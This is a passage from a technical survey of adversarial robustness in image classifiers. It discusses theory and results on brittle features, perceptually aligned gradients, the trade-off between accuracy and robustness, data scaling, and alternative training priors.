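where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and setting ε to zero gives clean accuracy. For the standard rule the fraction is 5/2.24 without an attack and (5 − 6.01)/2.24 with one.

| Rule | Weight on brittle direction relative to the other | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack of 0.3 | Angle between the weights and the line joining the class means |
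|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% | 76° |
| Robust training, 1/λ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 90.8% | 76.9% | 49° |
| First direction only | 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 11° |

The robust rule does better on both measures than a rule that ignores the brittle direction. The prior reduces the weight on that direction but still lets the rule use it, and the attacker's budget determines how far the prior overrides the data. The best linear rule gets about 78% against this attack, which is not much better than the robust rule.

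The last column illustrates the third theorem. The gradient of a linear classifier with respect to its input points along its weights, which is the direction of change the classifier responds to most. A person would expect moving an input along the line from one class mean to the other to change its class. Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training reduces the largest possible angle between the gradient and this line. The cosine of that angle is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest learned variance divided by the smallest. Here κ falls from 100 to 8.7, and the largest possible angle falls from 79° to 53°.

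### How far the theory reaches

These results depend on strong assumptions. Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, data are unlimited, and the learner always ends up with a linear rule. The attacker makes each point less probable under its own class, whereas a real attack on a classifier pushes points towards a wrong class.

To get a formula for the covariance, Ilyas and colleagues also restricted the perturbation to a linear function of the point's deviation from its class mean, and required it to stay within the budget only on average. This simplified problem approaches the original one as the number of dimensions grows, so a two-dimensional example illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. In the example, 1/λ = 0.1 corresponds to a typical perturbation length of about 0.29, close to the 0.3 used in the table. The second theorem holds only for budgets below a limit that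 depends on the data. The third compares worst cases over all possible class means, so it doesn't guarantee a better angle for each mean. As printed, the first theorem penalizes the length of the perturbation, but its proof fits a penalty on the squared length, as used above.

### Gradients that people can read

Deep networks violate nearly all these assumptions, but adversarial training changes their gradients in the way the third theorem suggests. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture of which pixels most affect the prediction, using networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet. The pictures looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained ones they showed the object's edges and outlines with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values.

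Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks with budgets far larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 and attacked with one of 4.7, fifteen times as large. Attacks on a standard network produced images that looked like noisy originals, while attacks on a robust network often produced images that looked like members of another class. In the robust case, blending the original with the attacked image gave a plausible series of pictures in between. The evidence consists of example images, and they called their experiments exploratory.

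Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered a more general explanation, based on the thin sheet that natural images fill within the space of all possible images. Let f be the model's output for one class, u a small amount of random noise, and u_off the part of the noise that points away from the sheet. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

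The left side is the share of the model's sensitivity that comes from off-sheet changes, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the sheet. A model with little sensitivity to off-sheet changes must therefore have a gradient that lies mostly along the sheet, so a step along the gradient leads to another natural-looking image. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, but the model has to stay sensitive along the sheet to classify its training images, so training mainly reduces its sensitivity to off-sheet changes.

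Srinivas and colleagues tested this by comparing classifiers' gradients with those of image-generating models, and found that the similarity rose with off-sheet robustness. Averaging predictions over noisy copies of an image also produced readable gradients, as did penalising large gradients directly. Readable gradients therefore result from robustness in general and do not require an attacker during training. Srinivas and colleagues also identified a regime of "excessive robustness", so a larger budget is not always better.

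Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the ideal classifier has readable gradients. This seems to conflict with the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, where the most accurate rule is the one with the badly aligned gradient. The difference arises because Srinivas and colleagues define the ideal classifier on a noisy version of the data, since real data don't determine how a classifier should behave away from the sheet. Adding noise raises the variance in every direction, much as robust training does in the Gaussian model, and the choice of noise still builds in the prior.

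### Representations that can be inverted and edited

Engstrom and colleagues used the same procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had used to rebuild their training images. They changed one photograph until its representation, the list of numbers in a network's next-to-last layer, was as close as possible to that of a second, unrelated photograph. As before, the result usually still looked like the first photograph when they used a standard network, but like the second when they used an adversarially trained one. With the adversarially trained network, the result resembled the second photograph even when that photograph showed an object outside the training classes.

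Measurements support the pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the first photograph could change, they could still closely match the second photograph's representation in the standard network. In the robust network, they could do this only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training. Invariance to small changes had therefore altered how the network responded to large ones, even though the training objective does not require this.

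They then changed images to make one number in the representation as large as possible. In standard networks this produced abstract patterns or hardly altered the starting image. In robust networks it produced recognisable things, and increasing the same number produced the same kind of thing from different starting images. By stopping the process early, they could edit a photograph, for example adding stripes to an animal. Test photographs in which that number was naturally high tended to show the same concept, which suggests the procedure reveals what the network responds to.

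### Can an explanation be both faithful and readable?

These results matter for interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used, and readable if it shows features people recognise. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation can be both while a model relies on non-robust features. If a model classifies a picture as a cat partly because of a faint pattern, an explanation that shows only the ears leaves out part of the cause, but including the pattern will make the explanation look like noise.

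Researchers often make pictures of a standard network's features more recognisable by favouring smooth or natural-looking results. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this hides features the model uses. Engstrom and colleagues add that it makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the model and how much from the researcher's assumptions. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that researchers have to build the human prior into training, because adding it afterwards misrepresents the model.

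The argument is sound for patterns that mean nothing to people. It is weaker if, as Springer and colleagues suggested, many brittle features are small pieces of recognisable objects, because people could then name those pieces in an explanation. A readable gradient is also only a partial explanation, because it shows which pixels matter for small changes to one image but not how the network combines them.

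Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether robust training makes the mechanism itself easier to recover. Elimadi further trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, one in the standard way and the others adversarially, with perturbations added to the numbers that represent each token. The copies had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The standard copy and the most robust copy both did this more than 99% of the time, but the most robust copy used 26% fewer features, as counted with a sparse autoencoder.

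Elimadi then looked for a circuit, a small set of the model's 32,491 internal connections that reproduces the behaviour when the other connections carry misleading signals. The table shows how many connections were needed.

| Share of the behaviour reproduced | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

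A rough explanation of the standard model requires fewer connections than one of the robust model, but a nearly complete explanation of the robust model requires only an eighth as many as one of the standard model. This result fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues, because the robust model's advantage appears only when an explanation has to be highly faithful. It also shows that a model with fewer features does not always have a smaller mechanism. The evidence covers one small model and mainly one task. On a second task, comparing years, the robust copy performed noticeably worse, which makes its lower feature count harder to interpret.

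### A norm is a crude stand-in for perception

The prior is only as good as the perturbation set. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip and four perturbations of equal ℓ∞ size. Random noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave the rose hip recognisable, while the fourth perturbation turns the photograph into an image of a different class. A budget large enough to include the three harmless changes also includes the fourth, so a model that keeps the same prediction throughout the budget will misclassify the fourth image. A smaller budget leaves out harmless changes that the model should ignore.

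This already happens to some extent at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a robust network that AutoAttack fooled on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Excluding all the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small and its participants were not independent, but it suggests that no model could reach 100% on this benchmark.

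Attacks with equal budgets can also differ greatly in appearance. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks with the same limit of 8/255 on street photographs. One changed 99.3% of the pixels and the other changed 61.3%. The first also had 7.7 times the perceptual distance by LPIPS, which compares two images through a neural network's internal responses. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, has a similar weakness. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), capping the change to any single value at 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance of one ℓ1 attack by about 68%, though LPIPS is a computed distance and does not directly measure what people can see.

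Using such a measure as the budget has its own difficulty, because attackers can fool the network that computes it. Muthukumar and colleagues instead propose a measure called projected displacement, which takes account of the direction of a change:

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\sup_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Each u is an unsafe direction, one that eventually leads from x to an image with a different true label, and g(x,u) is the distance to that image. The measure is therefore the largest fraction of the way to another class that δ moves the image. Random noise scores low even when it is large, because it is spread over many directions and moves the image only a little along any unsafe one. Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training images of other classes. This puts more human knowledge into the perturbation set, and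 users can also specify which classes are similar and which parts of an image matter. But the method still relies on straight lines between photographs, and most of these lines pass through images that don't look like anything in particular.

### Robustness to other changes

A model trained to ignore one set of changes may remain sensitive to others. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 changes each colour value by at most about 0.03. A typical ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, which lets an attacker change twelve values across their full range. The total change is about an eighth of what the ℓ∞ attacker may make, but the network has not been trained to ignore such large changes to individual values.

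*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench against attacks under several norms. Robust accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

Researchers can train against several norms at once, but improving robustness to one can reduce robustness to another. The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all three of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. *RAMP* (2024) reports 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, the best results at the time. *S2O* (2026) reports a further improvement on CIFAR-10 from adding a penalty based on weight statistics to the same framework.

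Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, trained one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then found a path of intermediate networks between them. Networks near each end best resisted the attack used to train that end, while ℓ2 robustness was highest in between. No single network resisted every type of attack best, so they combined several into one model that chooses among them for each input. The combined model beat the strongest other method they tested by 2.4 points of union accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

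Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with natural changes, where adversarial training helps with blur but hurts with fog. It hurts even more with severe contrast changes, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.7% to 55.3%. Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail (high frequencies) and more dependent on broad areas of light and colour (low frequencies), which fog and contrast changes affect.

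Training on low-frequency noise can reduce a network's accuracy on foggy images. When Yin and colleagues trained with noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The network had learned the invariance it was trained for, since it became more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but real fog has a structure that the noise lacked.

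Training on more kinds of change does not reliably solve the problem either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training on either blur or noise, without a worst-case search, improved accuracy on that corruption but not on the other. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks on a CIFAR-10 network already robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. Further training against norm-bounded attacks helped with most attacks that imitate natural corruptions, but training against most of these corruption-like attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

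## Does giving up non-robust features cost accuracy?

If brittle features help a classifier, a training method that discourages them should lower its accuracy on unmodified images. That happened in the Gaussian example, and it happens with deep networks too. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in the standard way, adversarially, and on batches that were half unmodified and half perturbed. They tested each robust network at the ℓ∞ budget it had trained with:

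| ℓ∞ budget | Standard: clean | Standard: robust | Half and half: clean | Half and half: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 1.0% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 0.1% | 88.3% | 55.6% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 37.6% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The loss of clean accuracy grows with the budget. At 8/255, mixing unmodified images into training raises clean accuracy by about five points but lowers robust accuracy by about four. On MNIST, however, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.36% compared with 99.31% for standard training. Researchers disagree about whether the loss on harder datasets is unavoidable or comes from too little data and imperfect training methods.

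### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable in their constructed problem, which has one strong feature that matches the label with probability p and many weak features with a small mean in the label's direction. Suppose the attacker may change every feature by at least twice that mean. Then any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

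$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof runs as follows.

1. As in the earlier worked example, the attacker shifts every weak feature by twice its mean against the label, so the weak features follow the distribution for the opposite label.
2. Let α be how often the classifier answers against both kinds of feature when they point to the same class. Let β be how often it sides with the strong feature when they point to different classes.
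3. On clean data, the weak features always point to the correct class. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, so the classifier's error rate is pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.
4. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. The classifier is right only if it sides with a correct strong feature or answers against both kinds when both are wrong. Its accuracy is therefore pβ + (1 − p)α.
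5. Multiplying the clean error rate by p/(1 − p) gives pβ + αp²/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, this is at least as large as the accuracy under attack.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points. The bound holds for any classifier, however much data it was trained on, even if the attacker doesn't know which classifier is in use.

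The result depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong, because the bound would disappear if p were 1. Tsipras and colleagues say that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human performance therefore may not show that real images allow both accuracy and robustness.

### When training misses a rule that is both accurate and robust

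A model can also be brittle when an accurate, robust rule exists, as the cluster problems of Frei and colleagues showed. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional problem in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss produces an accurate but brittle classifier, while robust training finds the robust one by ignoring a predictive feature.

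A noise-free version of the problem above shows how this can happen. Suppose the strong feature always equals the label y, and each of 100 weak features always equals 0.2y. Gradient descent on a linear classifier, starting from zero, gives the strong feature a weight proportional to 1 and each weak feature a weight proportional to 0.2, because every training example pushes the weights in this direction. The score for the correct class is then 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 5. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.3 can lower the score by 0.3 × (1 + 100 × 0.2), or 6.3, which reverses every prediction. A rule that uses only the strong feature is just as accurate and withstands any change smaller than 1. Robustness doesn't reduce accuracy here, because the weak features add no information to the strong one.

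### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that common image datasets allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Their proof assumes that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and uses a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, it is still within r of a cat and more than r from every dog, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

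They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. A classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust only if this distance is at least twice the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
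| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass if a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and restricted ImageNet are excluded. Yang and colleagues point out that Tsipras and colleagues' problem would fail this test because its two classes overlap. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

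That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every possible cat and dog, so the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn it from examples. Separation is also weak evidence that the classes are learnable. If someone shuffled all the labels in CIFAR-10, the classes would still be separated as long as no two photographs were nearly identical, and the theorem would still imply that a perfect, robust classifier exists for the meaningless labels.

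The human evaluation described earlier also gives direct evidence that the classes come closer together than the measurements suggest. Some attacks within 8/255 turned a CIFAR-10 photograph into an image that most people assigned to a different class. Possible images from different classes can therefore be that close, even though no two photographs from different classes in the dataset are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the available images, and expect such close cases to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

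Their training experiments are more informative. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on test images, so it had found a robust rule for the images it knew and failed to generalise it. Standard remedies for overfitting helped in some cases. Yang and colleagues combined dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. On SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% in one such comparison. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it left robust accuracy about the same. (These robust accuracies come from a ten-step PGD attack, so AutoAttack would probably give lower ones.)

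### How much data does robust learning need?

A large gap between training and test accuracy suggests a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed the problem mentioned earlier, where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one needs many more. The two classes have means θ and −θ in d dimensions, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each dimension has standard deviation σ proportional to d^{1/4}.

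A rough calculation shows where the extra examples go. The learner averages n examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The weights are θ plus noise of about σ/√n in each dimension. A typical input scores about d in favour of its correct class, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels out. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, can exploit the noise in every dimension at once and lower the score by about εdσ/√n. For the classifier to survive, √n must exceed roughly εσ, so n must grow with

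$$\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\ \propto\ \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than ε²√d/log d training examples, up to a constant factor, no learning algorithm can get much better than 50% accuracy under attack.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data, though. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all −1 or 1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to −1 or 1 before classification removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so the extra examples are no longer needed. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, which helps explain why robustness is easier to achieve on them. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

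Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. A classifier fails under attack only if it misclassifies the original image or the attack changes its prediction, and checking for a changed prediction does not require knowing the correct class. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used this fact to improve robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with unlabelled images.

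More data does not always narrow the gap in clean accuracy. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in simple problems like those Schmidt and colleagues studied, extra examples can help the standard model more than the robust one, so the gap widens before it eventually shrinks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can even lower a robust model's clean accuracy. With real images, Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that robust training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce but reduced it on the full training set.

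### What extra data has achieved

Since then, researchers have trained on tens of millions of artificial photographs from diffusion models. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, drawing on a pool of 50 million. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255:

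| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both accuracies rise by about 17 points. If the loss of clean accuracy came only from giving up useful features, more images of the same kind should not have recovered so much of it. The gain is probably larger than it would be for a convolutional network, because vision transformers overfit badly on small datasets.

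*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and the amount of training data matters greatly. The training schedule can matter too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ignition Phase* that standard training before adversarial training improves clean accuracy at similar robustness and reduces the resources needed for training by 8% to 25%.

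The best published models now have both much higher clean accuracy and much higher robust accuracy than those of 2018. The CIFAR figures below come from Wu and colleagues, who also list the model that led RobustBench at the time. The ImageNet figures come from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. All robust accuracies were measured against AutoAttack.

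| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Earlier RobustBench leader | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
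| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust ViT-L/2 is slightly more accurate on clean images than the standard network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. But the best standard networks now reach nearly 100%, so a gap of about four points remains.

The ImageNet figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so their margin of error is about three points, and the budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues tested 21 robust ImageNet models, and Swin-L had the highest clean and robust accuracy. Larger models tend to do better on both measures, so this result doesn't rule out a trade-off. Comparisons within one architecture still show a loss of clean accuracy. A standard ViT-B/16 classifies 81.1% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly, about six points more than the robust one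 in the table.

### Can scale close the remaining gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to predict how far more data and larger networks could take robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

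$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, α and β are constants. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect images and unlimited scale. The researchers' best network, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 73.7% and took more than 10²¹ operations to train. They estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

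An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it assumes that training methods and architectures stay the same. Wu and colleagues have already scored 1.3 points higher with a different architecture. The predicted ceiling is easier to believe, because people also score about 90% on the attacked images, according to the same study. The invalid images described earlier seem to account for most of the remaining errors.

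### Images that only the robust network gets right

Robust training also corrects some errors, which a comparison of overall accuracy doesn't show. *Natural Jammers* compares a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The standard network is 5.7 points more accurate overall because it alone is right on 10.0% of the images, while the robust network alone is right on 4.3%.

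The researchers attribute the standard network's errors on that 4.3% to misleading non-robust features, or "natural jammers". To test this, they removed high frequencies from the images, which blurs fine detail, and ran the standard network again. A smaller cut-off radius removes more detail.

| Correct on the original image | Number of images | Standard network: accuracy before filtering | Standard network: accuracy after filtering |
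|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 33,071 (66.1%) | 100% | 85.1% (radius 50) |
| Standard network only | 5,002 (10.0%) | 100% | 23.7% (radius 30) |
| Robust network only | 2,140 (4.3%) | 0% | 31.8% (radius 50) |
| Neither | 9,787 (19.6%) | 0% | – |

The standard network now correctly classified nearly a third of the images that only the robust network had got right before, but it misclassified most of the images that it alone had got right. Zooming in on the centre of the picture had a similar effect. According to the study, this suggests that many misleading patterns lie near the edges or in the background.

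In another test, the researchers combined the fine detail of a "jammed" image with the coarse content of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label in 0.17% of cases, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When a jammed image's own fine detail and coarse content were recombined, the network kept the wrong label in 99.9% of cases. The researchers conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of the same image, and call this "spectral-spatial locking".

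The 99.9% result adds little, because putting the parts back together restores the original image. The 0.17% result shows that the misleading detail doesn't carry its label over to other pictures. But every host image was easy for both networks, so its coarse content may have outweighed the added detail. A stronger test of locking would shift the fine detail slightly within the same picture.

### How much of the recovery is selection?

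The researchers selected the robust-only images because the standard network got them wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at 0% and can only stay there or rise when the images are changed. Its accuracy on the standard-only images starts at 100% and can only stay there or fall. Filtering would therefore move accuracy in opposite directions on the two sets even if misleading fine detail played no part. The 23.7% comes from a harsher filter than the 31.8%, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

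Random guessing among 1,000 classes could not restore 31.8% of the images. But for many borderline images the correct class is probably a close second, and almost any small change could move it into first place. Other results in *Natural Jammers* suggest that many of the images are borderline. On the robust-only images, the standard network gives its wrong answer an average probability of just 52%. When the researchers cropped 2% from the edges of every picture, 738 of the 2,140 robust-only images left the set and 873 others entered it. The study calls this turnover a "substitution paradox", but it is to be expected if small changes tip borderline images either way.

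Which images are "jammed" also depends heavily on the networks used. Robust-only sets from different architectures typically overlapped by less than 15%, measured as the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across 17 robust networks, the share of robust-only images stayed between 3.1% and 5.3%. That stability could mean that misleading features consistently affect about the same share of images, or only that separately trained networks usually disagree at about that rate.

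The study doesn't report a recovery rate for the images that neither network got right. That rate would be a useful comparison, since the standard network starts at 0% on those images too, but an imperfect one, because many of them may be hard for any network. A better control would use two standard ResNet-50s with different random starting weights. Researchers could take the images that only one of them gets right, filter them, and measure what share the other then recovers. Subtracting that share from 31.8% would give a fairer estimate of the errors that non-robust features cause.

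Even if the recovery is real, filtering isn't worthwhile. It recovers about 680 of the robust-only images but causes new errors on about 4,900 images that both networks had classified correctly.

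## How else can knowledge of the expected features be added?

Adversarial training trains a model to ignore certain changes, but doesn't specify which features it should use. Other methods specify the wanted features more directly, through extra terms in the loss, altered training images, or hand-designed parts of the network. Several initially had robust accuracies close to those of adversarial training, but stronger attacks have since lowered some of those figures, in one case from 62% to 11%.

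### Marking the parts of an image that matter

The simplest thing a person can tell a model is where to look. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a loss that uses a mask A for each training input, with a 1 at every value that a person considers irrelevant and a 0 elsewhere:

$$L_{CE}+\lambda\sum_{d}\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log p_k(x)\Big)^2$$

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when a small change to an irrelevant value would change the predicted probabilities, so the network learns to ignore the background. This defence doesn't stop an attacker from changing the pixels on the object itself, which can also contain brittle patterns.

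A graded map of importance gives the network more information than a mask. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, used ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people highlighted the parts of photographs that help to recognise the object. The maps cover nearly 200,000 ImageNet images and concentrate on such things as animals' faces and the wheels of cars. A training routine called the neural harmonizer compares each human map φ with a map g of the network's gradient. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the loss is

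$$L_{CE}+\lambda\sum_i\big\|\,z(P_i(g))^+-z(P_i(\phi))^+\big\|_2$$

P_i blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, z rescales it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Images without a human map contribute only the cross-entropy.

Linsley and colleagues measured robustness by searching for the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction and averaging its ℓ2 length over 1,000 images. The average was 14.69 for a harmonised ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Successful attacks on harmonised networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network did. In one example, the attack distorted only a monkey's face.

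The attack was PGD with only three steps, repeated with different budgets. An attack this weak can miss smaller perturbations that would also work, and may miss more of them on some networks than on others. An AutoAttack score at a fixed budget would be much better evidence. The match with human maps is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can change a monkey's face by amounts too small for anyone to see.

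### Training for readable gradients

Adversarially trained networks have gradients that people can read. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, turned this around and trained networks to have readable gradients, without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss is

$$L_{CE}+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\ g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

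where f_t is the network's score for class t, C is the number of classes, and g(x,t) is a target direction, meaning a change that ought to make image x look more like class t.

Nobody can write down the correct direction for every image, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. One points from the image towards the average of all training images of class t. A more principled one uses a diffusion model, through Bayes' rule:

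$$\nabla_x\log p(t\,|\,x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\,|\,t)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

Diffusion models learn to estimate both terms on the right for slightly noisy images. People therefore supply little more than the class labels and the decision that a gradient should point towards natural-looking images of the class.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

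| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the linear rule's accuracy depends only on the direction of its gradient. Accuracy under attack rises from 32.6% to 76.9% when the gradient is turned to point along the line joining the class means, though clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 85.1%. Turning the gradient guarantees much less for a deep network, because the gradient can change direction a short distance from the image.

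The method does best where adversarial training performs poorly, as on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. The diffusion version reached 74.79% clean accuracy and 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255 on this dataset, compared with 54.90% and 28.30% for adversarial training. Even the class average, which needs only the labelled images, did better than adversarial training there. These comparisons are now out of date because larger networks and generated images have made adversarial training much stronger.

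### Altering the training images

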